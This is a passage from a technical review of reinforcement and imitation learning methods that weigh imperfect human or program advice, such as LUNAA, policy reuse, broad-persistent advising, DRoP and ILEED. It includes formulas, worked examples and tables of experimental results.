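The classifier recognized about 68% of uncertain answers, so it would wrongly label about a third of them as certain. That is far more than the 5% in LUNAA's main gridworld simulation but less than the 50% at which LUNAA fell behind an agent without an advisor. The comparison is too favorable, however, because the classifier learned to predict people's reported uncertainty, not whether their answers were correct.

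### Trust in the agent's own policy

LUNAA's trust in the advisor depends on the state, but its self-confidence still depends only on elapsed time. Self-confidence could instead be based on a measure of how much the agent has learned.

*Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) applied state-by-state trust in action advice to agents that learned to find an object in three-dimensional mazes modeled on *Minecraft*. A deep Q-network estimated the value of each action from the image on the screen. At each step, an arbiter selected whether the agent moved at random, followed the network or followed the advisor. The agent moved at random throughout the first 600 episodes and about 1% of the time from episode 2,000 on. On the remaining steps, it followed the advisor only if the advice passed two random checks.

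The confidence check uses the network's loss, which measures how far its value estimates are from the targets it is learning. The probability of passing is

1 / (1 − ½ ln(loss / highest loss so far))

The advice always passes when the loss is at its highest. At half of that level it passes 74% of the time, at a tenth 46%, and at a hundredth 30%. The agent therefore uses the advice less often as its network improves, at a pace that depends on the network rather than on a fixed schedule.

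The consensus check tracks how often the advisor and the network recommend the same action. Each agreement slightly raises the probability of passing, and each disagreement slightly lowers it. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the current probability, but this makes sense as a cap only if it takes the smaller.) Starting from 1, the probability falls to a half after about 230 disagreements in a row. Below a half, an agreement raises it about five times as much as a disagreement lowers it. An advisor who agrees with the network a quarter of the time, as might happen when guessing among four actions, would therefore stay near a half.

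Lin and colleagues tested the agent with a simulated advisor. On a hard maze with accurate advice, it found the best policy faster than a network without an advisor, and its results varied much less between training runs. On an easy maze, advice made no difference. At 50% accuracy, the agent did about as well as the network alone. The consensus check, meant to protect the agent from bad advice, slightly slowed learning when the advice was perfect. Lin and colleagues found it unclear whether the check helped when the advice was poor. One problem is that early in training, the network is usually wrong when it disagrees with a good advisor, but the disagreement still counts against the advisor.

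Both checks use one number for the whole maze, so an advisor's mistakes in one half would also lower the agent's trust in the other half. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated advisor made random errors at the same rate in every state.

A bad policy can also have a low loss, because the loss compares the network's estimates with targets that come partly from its own estimates. In a task with a single distant reward, if the agent has never reached the goal, its network can learn to predict zero everywhere, with a loss close to zero. An agent using this check would then become confident in its policy even though it has learned nothing about the task.

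LUNAA-TIP, the successor to LUNAA, makes trust in the agent's policy depend on the state as well. Kempf, who published LUNAA under her earlier name, Scherf, describes it in her doctoral dissertation, *Learning from Imperfect Human Input in Interactive Machine Learning* (2025). LUNAA-TIP aims to separate states where the agent has good reason to trust its policy, for example because it has visited them many times, from states where it would do better to follow the advisor.

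Suppose, for illustration, that self-confidence in a state is n / (n + 10), where n is the number of visits. Kempf may have used a different formula. Self-confidence is then 0.9 after 90 visits and 0.17 after two. If the trust weight is 0.95 in both states, LUNAA's rule would make the agent follow the advisor 10% of the time in the well-visited state and 83% of the time in the state visited twice. With a single self-confidence of 0.9 for the whole task, the agent would follow the advisor 10% of the time in both states, ignoring most of the good advice in the state where it needs help most.

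Visit counts measure how familiar a state is to the agent, not whether the agent knows what to do there. After 90 visits to square B, a robot that always followed the recommendation "down" would have a self-confidence of 0.9 in a policy it had copied from the mistaken advisor.

*Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis des vom BMFTR geförderten Vorhabens* (Koert, Kempf and colleagues, 2025), the German final report on the research project behind LUNAA, adds that the team built five measures of the policy's uncertainty into the algorithm and compared them. The team also replaced LUNAA's simple behavioral cues with a real-time version of the classifier from *Are You Sure?*. In gridworlds with simulated advice, LUNAA-TIP learned faster than LUNAA, which outperformed a method whose trust did not depend on the state. Because the advice was simulated, the difference between the two versions is more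 direct evidence for the value of state-dependent trust in the policy than for the value of reading human behavior.

The team then tested LUNAA-TIP on a robot with 26 participants, some of whose advice was wrong. Kempf, Maurer and colleagues give the full account in *Can I Trust You?*. According to Kempf, the algorithm was more robust to incorrect advice than one whose trust in its own policy was the same in every state, and the experiments supported using signs of human uncertainty to detect unreliable advice. The task involved perceptual uncertainty, meaning that participants had to judge something hard to perceive. People can often tell when they are unsure of such judgments, as they could with the unfamiliar containers, so the task suited the classifier better than the colored boxes would have.

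## Reusing stored advice

In LUNAA, the chance that the agent follows stored advice instead of its own policy (the reuse probability) depends on how much the agent trusts the advice in the current state. Other methods also store advice, but most of them lower this probability on a fixed schedule. They differ mainly in how they decide which states a piece of advice applies to.

### Reusing an old policy

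The schedule comes from *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006), whose method is designed for an agent that has learned one task and now faces another in the same environment. The advisor is the agent's own old policy. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise uses the policy it is learning, with some random exploration. In the experiments, ψ started each episode at 1 and shrank by a factor of 0.95 after every step, falling to about 50% after 14 steps and 8% after 50. The old policy therefore chose most of the actions early in each episode, and the new one gradually took over.

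Fernández and Veloso tested this on a simulated office floor of 24 × 21 squares, where a robot had up to 100 steps to reach a goal. The reward was 1 at the goal, discounted for each step. When the old policy led to a goal in the same room as the new goal, the average discounted reward passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and settled around 0.2. When the old goal was far from the new one, the average stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

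To avoid bad choices of this kind, they let the agent choose from a library of old policies. The agent records each policy's average reward W over the episodes in which it reused that policy. It then selects a policy for the next episode with probability proportional to e^(τW), where τ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per episode. If two policies have averages of 0.2 and 0.05, the agent is about twice as likely to choose the first after 100 episodes and about 1,800 times as likely after 1,000. When no policy in the library was useful, the agent learned about as well as a greedy learner that started from scratch.

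This selection rule responds to evidence, but it keeps only one score for each policy. If an old policy were excellent in one wing of the building and useless in the other, the agent would give it a middling score and reuse it equally often in both.

### Storing recommendations for each state

Bignold and colleagues adapted the method to advice that arrives one state at a time. In most earlier work, the agent used each recommendation once and discarded it, so the advisor had to repeat it whenever the agent returned to that state. Their "persistent" agent follows a new recommendation immediately and also stores it for that state. On later visits without new advice, it follows the stored recommendation with a probability that starts at 80%. Otherwise, and in states without stored advice, it uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1.

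According to the paper, the reuse probability "decreases by 5% each episode". This could mean subtracting five percentage points or multiplying by 0.95, and the two give different curves.

| Episodes completed | Subtracting 5 points | Multiplying by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 55% | 62% |
| 10 | 30% | 48% |
| 16 | 0% | 35% |
| 20 | 0% | 29% |
| 50 | 0% | 6% |

Bignold and colleagues do not make clear whether the probability of following stored advice decays by subtraction or multiplication. They write that the agent eventually relies only on its own policy, which fits subtraction, since multiplication never quite reaches zero. But Fernández and Veloso use multiplication, and Bignold and colleagues attribute one poor result to advice that lost its influence too slowly, which is more likely under multiplication. An agent that visited an advised state once per episode would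 follow the stored advice about seven times in total under subtraction and 16 times under multiplication.

The probability of reusing stored advice needs to fall because storage can turn a random error into a systematic one. An agent that stores a wrong recommendation repeats it every time it returns to that state, even though the advisor may have given the right advice on a later visit. In Bignold and colleagues' study of human advice, one simulated advisor for mountain car, a task in which a car must escape a valley, had the human accuracy of 94.9%. It gave about 255 recommendations per run, so about 13 were probably wrong. These errors were never corrected, because the advisor did not comment again on states with stored advice. An agent that always followed stored advice did well for the first few episodes, but as wrong recommendations accumulated, the car could no longer build enough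 momentum to leave the valley. The agent with a falling reuse probability did better than both this agent and one that learned alone.

The researchers also compared agents that stored advice with agents that used it once. The table shows the average number of times the advisor had to intervene per run.

| Simulated advisor | Accuracy | Interventions without storage | Interventions with storage | Effect of storage on learning |
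|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice, perfect | 100% | 54,083 | 253 | None |
| Action advice, realistic | 94.9% | 134,590 | 255 | Faster |
| Action advice, pessimistic | 47.4% | 193,170 | 63 | Worse |
| Feedback, perfect | 100% | 58,355 | 668 | Slightly slower |
| Feedback, realistic | 48.5% | 486,503 | 117 | Faster |
| Feedback, pessimistic | 24.2% | 500,499 | 47 | Neither agent solved the task |

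Storing advice greatly reduced the advisor's work, although the simulation guaranteed much of the reduction by limiting the advisor to one recommendation per state, or one judgement per state and action. Storing the pessimistic action advice was harmful because the agent repeated bad recommendations that it would otherwise have followed once.

With realistic feedback, the agent that stored judgements learned faster than an agent without an advisor, even though more than half of the judgements were wrong. Bignold and colleagues attribute this to the falling reuse probability, which lets the agent eventually disregard mistakes. Another likely reason is that the agent received far less bad feedback than the advised agent without storage. It stored only 117 judgements, while the agent without storage kept receiving judgements on about a quarter of its steps and adding them to its reward. Comparing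 these two agents therefore does not isolate the effect of memory.

### Rules with conditions

Advice stored for one state doesn't help in a neighboring one. A person could instead give the agent a rule, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", which applies in every state where its condition holds. Bignold and colleagues organized this kind of advice with ripple-down rules, a technique for building a decision tree one correction at a time. Each node of the tree contains a condition, a recommendation and the state that prompted someone to add the node.

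Suppose an advisor knows what to do on the left slope of the valley, where the position is below −0.53, but nowhere else. The tree starts with a default that applies everywhere and tells the agent to use its own policy. The car is on the left slope and rolling right, and the advisor recommends accelerating right if the position is below −0.53. The agent adds this as an exception to the default. Later the car is on the same slope but rolling left. The tree still recommends right, and the advisor disagrees. The agent shows her the state that prompted the first rule next to the current one, and she picks out the difference, which is the direction of travel. She adds an exception:

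- Use the agent's own policy, unless:
  - the position is below −0.53: accelerate right, unless:
    - the velocity is below 0: accelerate left.

For a car at position −0.8 with velocity −0.02, both conditions hold and the deepest one wins, so the tree recommends left. At position 0.1, neither applies and the agent uses its own policy. The advisor never has to consider the whole tree, only the difference between two states. (The simulated advisor used an equivalent tree with a third, redundant rule.)

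Simulated advisors with four levels of knowledge gave the same information either state by state or as rules. The agents learned about equally fast either way, but the rules required far fewer interventions.

| Where the advisor knew what to do | Interventions, state by state | Interventions, rules |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 254 | 2 |
| Left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Lower half of the left slope | 139 | 3 |
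| Bottom of the valley | 45 | 3 |

Both agents ended up worse than an agent that learned alone when they had advice only for the bottom of the valley. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the reuse probability fell too slowly. That does not fully explain the result, because they had designed the advice to be optimal in the states it covered.

They also tested a simulated car with eight obstacle sensors and nine possible speeds. It earned a reward equal to its speed at every step and lost 100 points for each collision. The advisor knew only to turn left if there was an obstacle on the right, and right if there was one on the left. This advice is helpful but sometimes wrong, because the fastest route occasionally runs close to an obstacle. Agents given either state-by-state advice or rules drove farther and earned more than one without an advisor, with no considerable difference between the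 two kinds of advice. State-by-state advice took 232 interventions and rules took two. The experiment shows that a learner can benefit from advice with systematic errors if its influence fades. The researchers did not measure how long a person would take to think of a rule, which is probably longer than it takes to press a key.

A mistake in a rule also affects every state the rule covers. If an advisor gives 254 separate recommendations and gets 5% of them wrong, about 13 states will have bad advice. If she instead gives two rules that each cover half of the states, with the same error rate, there is about a 90% chance that both are right and a 10% chance that at least half of the states have bad advice. The expected share of states with bad advice is 5% in both cases, but rules make widespread bad advice much more likely.

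### Clusters of similar states

Conditions are easy to write when a state consists of a position and a velocity, but not when it is a camera image. With images, the agent also almost never returns to exactly the same state. *Towards a Broad-Persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley, 2023) proposes Broad-Persistent Advising (BPA), in which the agent groups the states itself. It uses K-means clustering, which assigns each state to the nearest of K centers, and stores advice for each cluster instead of each state.

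The elbow method, which stops adding clusters when another one would no longer make the groups much tighter, gave a K of 3 for balancing a pole on a cart and 4 for a simulated robot that had to find its way across a room using a 64 × 64 pixel overhead image. With an advisor who was right 94.9% of the time and gave advice on 47% of the steps, the agent that stored advice averaged 183.65 points on the pole task, compared with 178.9 for an agent that used advice once. On the robot task, the averages were 616 and 451. On the pole task, agents with a 47%-accurate advisor often failed to learn, with or without storage, and did worse than an agent with no advisor. That task has only two actions, so this advisor was slightly worse than a coin toss.

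Three clusters cannot describe a good policy for balancing a pole, because the agent has to push the cart left in some states and right in others that are almost the same. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) explained in an earlier paper on the method, *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, that the agent remembered advice for only a few steps because, with so few clusters, keeping it longer would produce many incorrect suggestions. If so, the method's gain on the pole task may come mostly from briefly repeating the advisor's latest recommendation, not from recognizing similar situations.

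However, it is unclear how long this memory lasts. In the text of both papers, the reuse probability starts at 80% and falls by 5% at each step, whereas Bignold and colleagues lower it once per episode. In the printed algorithm, by contrast, the agent uses stored advice only when it would otherwise have made a random move, so advice replaces exploration and is used less as exploration declines.

### Similarity in a learned space

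Liang and Cruz introduced a finer measure of similarity in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*. Their method, Encoder BPA, replaces the clusters with a neural network that turns the last 16 states into a list of numbers called a latent representation. They first trained the network to predict a skilled program's actions from those 16 states, so situations in which the program acts similarly tend to get similar representations.

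When the advisor recommends an action, the agent follows it and stores it with the current representation. When she is silent, the agent searches its memory in four steps:

1. It finds the stored situations whose cosine similarity to the present one exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and is 1 when they match exactly. The thresholds ranged from 0.95 to 0.995.
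2. It keeps the five most similar situations.
3. If there is a fixed set of actions, the five vote. If the action is a quantity such as a force, the agent averages the five recommendations.
4. It checks that the five agree well enough. In a vote, the winning action must have at least half of the votes. For an average, the recommendations must lie within a set distance of each other on average.

The agent then reuses the result with a probability that starts at 80%. Liang and Cruz lowered this probability more slowly than in the original BPA, so that advice would last longer, but they do not state the rate.

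The agreement test compares advice from similar situations, whereas LUNAA's repeat agreement compares advice from the same state. The agreement test has no effect on the pole task because there are only two actions, so one always gets at least three of the five votes and every set passes.

Liang and Cruz ran each method with nine random seeds on four tasks: balancing a pole with left and right pushes, balancing one with a continuous force, making a simulated four-legged robot walk, and the same walking task with the robot's speed hidden from the agent. The table shows how often the agent reused advice. LSTM and Mamba are types of network they used as encoders.

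| Method | Pole, two actions | Pole, continuous force | Walking | Walking, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BPA (number of clusters) | 6,032 (3) | 5,892 (4) | 141,952 (2) | 73,990 (4) |
| Encoder BPA, LSTM | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Encoder BPA, Mamba | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

Storing advice for exact states is useless in these tasks because states hardly ever repeat. But a high reuse count doesn't mean that advice was reused well. BPA reused advice most often on the walking task, where the elbow method had divided a 105-dimensional space into only two clusters, so advice for one posture was applied to a very wide range of others.

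Encoder BPA learned fastest early in training, with the largest gains on the walking tasks. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the gain may come from training the encoder on a skilled program's actions. This training gives the agent more information than it gets under the other methods, and a human advisor would have to demonstrate the task at length to provide it. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) extend advice to new states without this extra training. Their agent learns to imitate the advice it has already received.

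On the continuous pole task, Encoder BPA's rewards declined in later episodes, which Liang and Cruz attribute to inaccurate or inappropriate advice from the averaging. A likely example is a nearly upright pole, which needs a small push one way or the other. Stored pushes of +0.2 and −0.2 are close enough to pass the agreement test, but their average is no push. On the walking task, a looser similarity threshold helped early on but later kept the agent from converging.

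Encoder BPA was also sensitive to mistakes in the advice, and like the other methods it suffered when the researchers lowered the advisor's accuracy from 100% to 90% on the walking task. They note that the encoder finds relevant advice but does not evaluate its quality. A majority vote might have coped better. With two actions, the majority of five independent recommendations that are each right 90% of the time is right about 99% of the time. But the walking task uses averages, and every mistake that passes the agreement test shifts the average. Neither voting nor averaging would correct systematic errors.

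### Where advice applies and whether it is good

These methods use the state, matched either exactly or through latent representations, to decide where to apply advice. Their reuse probability falls with time, regardless of whether the advice worked. They therefore share the weakness of Knox and Stone's decay schedule: the agent relies on an advisor too much early on in states unfamiliar to the advisor, and too little later in states the advisor knows well. A better measure of similarity would not help, because it would only spread the advisor's bad advice to more states that resemble the unfamiliar ones.

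To set the reuse probability from evidence, the agent has to compare the advised action with the alternatives in each state, so it needs to keep trying both. A high reuse probability slows this comparison. Suppose the robot on the six-square floor has stored the mistaken recommendation "down" instead of "right" in square B. It follows the recommendation on 80% of its visits, and on most of the others it also moves down, because that is the only move it has learned to value. It tries "right" only when it both ignores the advice and explores at random, which at ε = 0.1 happens once in 200 visits. Without the stored advice, it would try "right" once in 40 visits.

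Some methods do vary the probability by state, but use familiarity as a substitute for evidence. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, studied an advisor that is itself a learning program. It gives advice in state s with probability

p(s) = min(1 − c_s / (c_t + d), ψ)

Here c_t and c_s count how often the advisor and the agent, respectively, have updated their value estimates in that state, and d is a delay that prolongs the advice. The advisor gives no advice in states it has never learned about. If d = 0 and the advisor has made 100 updates in a state, its probability of advising drops to a half when the agent has made 50 and to zero when the agent has made 100. If the advisor has made only five updates, it stops advising after the agent's fifth.

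Torrey and Taylor stopped training their advisors after 20 episodes to limit the advisors' expertise. In a maze, agents did about as well with this rule as with ordinary policy reuse, while using roughly a hundredth of the advice. On the mountain car task they learned significantly faster. Part of the gain may come from the agent's own count, which makes the advisor quickly stop advising in common states. The rule needs access to the advisor's learning history, which a person can't provide. Like visit counts, it measures how much the advisor has practiced rather than how skilled it is.

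*Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) uses only the agent's familiarity with a state to set the probability that it follows its teacher. This probability rises with the state's distance from those the agent knows. In a helicopter simulation and a business simulation, this allowed the agent to learn without crashes or bankruptcies. The method assumes that the teacher's actions are at least safer than random exploration. If states new to the agent are also new to the teacher, the agent will rely on the teacher most where the teacher is least reliable.

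Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, tested a rule that does use evidence. The agent keeps the advice for a state only if following it raises the value estimate Q of the advised action by more than a threshold. They compared this with two simpler rules, which reuse the advice for each state either a fixed number of times or with a probability that shrinks by a constant factor each time the agent follows it. The table shows each rule's best average result over all of training. In predator-prey, where four agents chase a fifth, fewer steps are better.

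| Rule | *Mario*, reward | Predator-prey, steps to capture | Robot soccer, attempts ending in a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,286 | 388 | 59.9% |
| Use advice once | 1,239 | 371 | 61.9% |
| Keep it while Q rises | 1,362 | 449 | 62.3% |
| Fixed number of reuses | 1,538 | 325 | 63.6% |
| Shrinking probability | 1,520 | 313 | 64.0% |

The rule based on evidence did worse than both simple rules in every task, and worse than no advice in predator-prey. Zhu and colleagues suggest that noise can mislead it. A more basic problem is that the rule compares an action's value with its own earlier value, when the agent needs to compare it with the values of the other actions. On the six-square floor, the robot's first move from A to B earns nothing and B's values are still zero, so the value of the correct move does not rise and the robot drops the advice. Later, once the robot has learned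 that square E is worth 9, the bad advice to go down from B raises the value of "down" from 0 to 4.05, with a learning rate of 0.5, and the robot keeps the advice.

### A reuse probability that learns from results

Wang and Taylor (2018), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge*, built a method, DRoP, that comes close to this comparison. It has no global reuse probability. A neural network first learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator would do in any state. The agent then keeps two extra estimates for each state: CP(s), the reward it can expect when it follows the demonstrator, and CQ(s), the reward it can expect when it follows its own policy. After each step, it updates the estimate for whichever source chose the action:

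C(s) ← (1 − F) × C(s) + F × [r + γ C(s′)]

In the version that worked best, the update rate F is smaller where the network is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

Most of the time, the agent follows the source with the higher estimate. With a small probability ε, it draws the source at random, with odds that depend on the two estimates, so it keeps testing both. If CP(s) = 5 and CQ(s) = 10, the formula gives the demonstrator a 45% chance in such a draw, so with ε = 0.1 the agent follows the demonstrator on about 4.5% of its visits to that state, not counting other exploration. In another state where the demonstrator does better, the agent follows the demonstrations more than 90% of the time, even late in training.

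Wang and Taylor tested DRoP on a pole-balancing task and on *Mario*, with five sets of demonstrations that ranged from random to highly skilled. Random demonstrations lowered the agent's initial performance, but its final performance was almost the same as without them, and by then it almost never reused them. The better the demonstrations, the more often the agent used them. When it received all five sets at once, it used the good ones more.

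These experiments show that DRoP can recognize a bad demonstrator, but not whether it can recognize one who is good in some states and bad in others, because the demonstration sets differed in overall quality.

DRoP could also discard good advice from such a demonstrator. According to Wang and Taylor's analysis, CP(s) converges to the value of following the demonstrator from s onward, not just for one step. Suppose that on the six-square floor a demonstrator correctly goes right in A but wrongly goes left in B. An agent that followed both moves would shuttle between the two squares and never reach the goal, so CP would be zero in both, and the agent would discard the good advice for A along with the bad advice for B. To keep the advice for A, it would have to estimate the value, 9, of taking the advised move once and then following its own best policy.

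## Estimating demonstrators' expertise without a reward signal

DRoP decides which source to follow by comparing rewards. In imitation learning, the agent has no rewards, only recordings of what demonstrators did in each state. The usual method, behavioral cloning, trains a policy to predict the recorded actions, so the agent copies poor demonstrators as faithfully as good ones. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih et al., 2022) introduces an alternative called ILEED, which estimates how skilled each demonstrator is in each state, using only the recordings and a note of who made each one.

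### Measuring accuracy without knowing the answers

The idea comes from research on people who label data. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of observers who contribute to patient records without knowing the true answers. This works because accurate observers agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

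Suppose that doctors X, Y and Z answer the same yes-or-no question about many patients and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Two doctors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, X and Y agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of patients, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%. Let b be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two doctors, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their b values. The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so X's b is √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which is an accuracy of 90%. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses this kind of multiplicative pattern to estimate the accuracy of several programs from their predictions alone.

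The calculation has two weaknesses. Doctors who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often, so we have to assume that most of the doctors do better than guessing. It also needs at least three doctors, because two doctors give only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies.

Dawid and Skene used expectation maximization, which also works when observers have different error rates for different answers. It starts with a guess at each observer's error rates and uses them to calculate how probable each answer is for each patient. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, warn that it can converge to a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. Yamagata and colleagues' algorithm for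 estimating C alternates between two steps in a similar way, but it checks the trainer against the agent's reward-based values instead of against other people.

In the Dawid-Skene model, an annotator's error rates are the same for every item with the same true answer. Later models let some items be harder than others, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the labels alone can determine these models' parameters.

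ILEED borrows most directly from *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, by Welinder, Branson and colleagues, which represents both images and annotators as vectors. An image's vector describes its visible attributes, and an annotator's vector gives the weight that person puts on each attribute. In one experiment, 40 online workers per image judged whether each of 240 pictures contained a duck. The model found three groups of workers from the labels alone: those who could tell ducks from everything else, those who confused ducks with grebes, and those who confused them with both grebes and geese. Its answers were right for 75.4% of the images, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote and 60.4% for a model with one ability per person and one difficulty per image.

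### How ILEED models a demonstrator

ILEED gives each state s a vector f(s), whose entries show how much each of several skills matters there. Each demonstrator i gets a vector ω of the same length, whose entries show how good the demonstrator is at each skill. The expertise level is

expertise = σ(f(s) · ω)

Here f(s) · ω is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's behavior is a blend of the optimal policy and random choice:

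probability of action a = expertise × (optimal policy's probability of a) + (1 − expertise) / (number of actions)

In ILEED, a demonstrator with an expertise level of 1 follows the optimal policy, and one with a level of 0 chooses actions at random. If actions are continuous, such as forces, ILEED instead divides the variance of the optimal policy's actions by the expertise level, so a level of 0.5 doubles the variance.

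Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the model with two skills, two demonstrators and three actions. Demonstrator 1, with the vector (50, −1.79), is good only at skill 1, and demonstrator 2, with (−1.79, 50), is good only at skill 2. The table shows how often each demonstrator chooses each action.

| State | State vector | Optimal policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs skill 1 | (1, 0) | 80 / 10 / 10% | 80 / 10 / 10% | 40 / 30 / 30% |
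| Needs both | (1, 1) | 0 / 50 / 50% | 0 / 50 / 50% | 0 / 50 / 50% |
| Needs skill 2 | (0, 1) | 10 / 10 / 80% | 30 / 30 / 40% | 10 / 10 / 80% |

In the state that needs skill 1, Demonstrator 2's inner product is −1.79, which gives an expertise level of 0.143. Demonstrator 2 therefore chooses the best action with probability 0.143 × 0.8 + 0.857 / 3 = 0.4. In the state that needs both skills, each demonstrator's inner product is 48.21, so both are experts.

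The learner sees only the actions and who took them. It uses maximum likelihood to find the policy, state vectors and demonstrator vectors that make the recorded actions most probable. Behavioral cloning averages the two demonstrators and assigns the actions probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% in the state that needs skill 1. ILEED can do better because Demonstrator 2's choices there look like Demonstrator 1's with random choices mixed in. Demonstrator 1's choices can't be explained the opposite way, because mixing in random choices only evens out the probabilities. The average log-likelihood per action is −0.807 for the true model and −0.865 for behavioral cloning.

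Random choices of this kind never change which action is most common. In this example, an agent that cloned both demonstrators and always took the most likely action would therefore act the same as one that always took the most likely action under ILEED's policy. Under ILEED's assumptions, knowing who is skilled helps mainly when the agent samples its actions or when there are too few recordings for the random choices to average out.

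The model also cannot represent an advisor who is worse than random. An expertise level of 0 implies choosing the best of four actions 25% of the time, so no level fits someone who chooses it only 20% of the time. Welinder and colleagues' model can represent such people. In another of their experiments, some workers misread an ambiguous instruction and gave inverted labels, and their model recovered the correct meaning by reversing the sign of those workers' vectors.

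### Expert play and noisy play can look alike

Suppose that ILEED could choose an expertise level freely for every demonstrator in every state. In the state that needs skill 1, it could then explain the recordings in two ways:

| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 80 / 10 / 10% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| Expertise of Demonstrator 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Expertise of Demonstrator 2 | 0.143 | 0.1 |

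A demonstrator who follows a mixed policy perfectly looks the same as one who follows a more decisive policy imperfectly. Both explanations predict the same actions, so no amount of data will separate them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

The vectors can solve this problem because they stop expertise levels from varying freely. The inner product is the log odds of an expertise level, and (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each demonstrator's log odds in the state that needs both skills must equal the sum of their log odds in the other two states. Under the false explanation, Demonstrator 1's log odds are 0.85 for skill 1 and −1.79 for skill 2. These sum to −0.94, which gives an expertise level of 0.28 in the state that needs both. At that level, Demonstrator 1 would choose the first action there at least 24% of the time, but never does so in the recordings. Raising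 Demonstrator 1's log odds for skill 2 would not make the false explanation fit, because it would also require Demonstrator 2's expertise to exceed 1.

Lemma 3.4 of the ILEED paper generalizes this argument. It assumes that the learner already knows the correct state vectors, that the learner can represent the true optimal policy, and that every demonstrator visits every state. Each state's vector must also be a weighted sum of other states' vectors. A false explanation rescales the expertise levels in each state by one factor, which is the same for all demonstrators. For each state, the lemma requires that no set of such factors keeps every demonstrator's log odds consistent with the weighted sum, except sets that leave that state's expertise levels unchanged. Under these conditions, the optimal policy is the unique best fit to the data. Each extra demonstrator adds another sum that the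 same factors must satisfy, so false explanations become harder to construct.

The assumption about state vectors matters because a learner that also had to estimate them could replace (1, 1) with (100, 10) in the example. Both demonstrators would again be experts in the state that needs both skills, and the false explanation would fit as well as the true one. ILEED does have to estimate these vectors. Beliaev and colleagues added a training signal that favors vectors from which a network can predict the next state's vector, hoping that similar states will get similar vectors. This may improve the vectors, but it does not guarantee the correct ones.

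### Why a single advisor is the hardest case

With only one demonstrator, the assumption that she is an expert everywhere always fits the data perfectly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED fits the data better than behavioral cloning unless all demonstrators behave identically, which is trivially true of a single demonstrator. Demonstrator 1's choices of 30 / 30 / 40% in the state that needs skill 2 could come from an expert if the best policy is 30 / 30 / 40%, from a poor player if it is 10 / 10 / 80%, or from a worse player if it is to always take the third action.

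Systematic errors are even more misleading. Suppose a demonstrator on the six-square floor always moves down in square B, where the correct move is to go right. If she were choosing at random, she would sometimes make other moves, so the only explanation that fits well is that moving down is optimal and she is a perfect expert. The apparent evidence of her skill gets stronger as she makes the mistake more consistently.

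Suppose we have one recording from each of two demonstrators, and in square B the first moves down and the second moves right. If right is optimal and the first demonstrator chooses at random among four moves, the pair of recordings has probability 1 × ¼ = ¼. If down is optimal and the second demonstrator is random, the probability is again ¼. If both are experts and the optimal policy picks each of the two moves half the time, it is ½ × ½ = ¼. The three explanations are therefore equally likely to produce these recordings. To choose between them, the learner needs outside evidence, such as a correct reward, checked answers, or more demonstrators whose mistakes differ.

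### Where state-dependent expertise helped

Beliaev and colleagues report that letting expertise levels vary by state did not improve performance in three of their four main experiments. Two of those three used human data. In all three, they gave each demonstrator a single level for the whole task.

One of the three used small grid worlds and ten simulated demonstrators, each following a trained policy with a fixed probability and otherwise acting at random. In a grid with moving obstacles, where only one demonstrator was competent, ILEED earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioral cloning. But when all ten demonstrators followed the trained policy 99% of the time, ILEED scored 0.94 and cloning 0.63. The demonstrators were then equally expert, so some of ILEED's advantage in this grid must have another source, perhaps how reliably each method trained. ILEED's training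 was uneven in the same grid with noisier demonstrators, where a single run beat the average demonstrator 37% of the time and the most likely policy from 20 runs did so 84% of the time.

The human data came from six people who steered a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two were "better" operators, two "okay" and two "worse". Across seven combinations of these groups, the agent completed the task 66.4% of the time with ILEED and 61.6% with the strongest version of behavioral cloning. When trained on everyone's demonstrations, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

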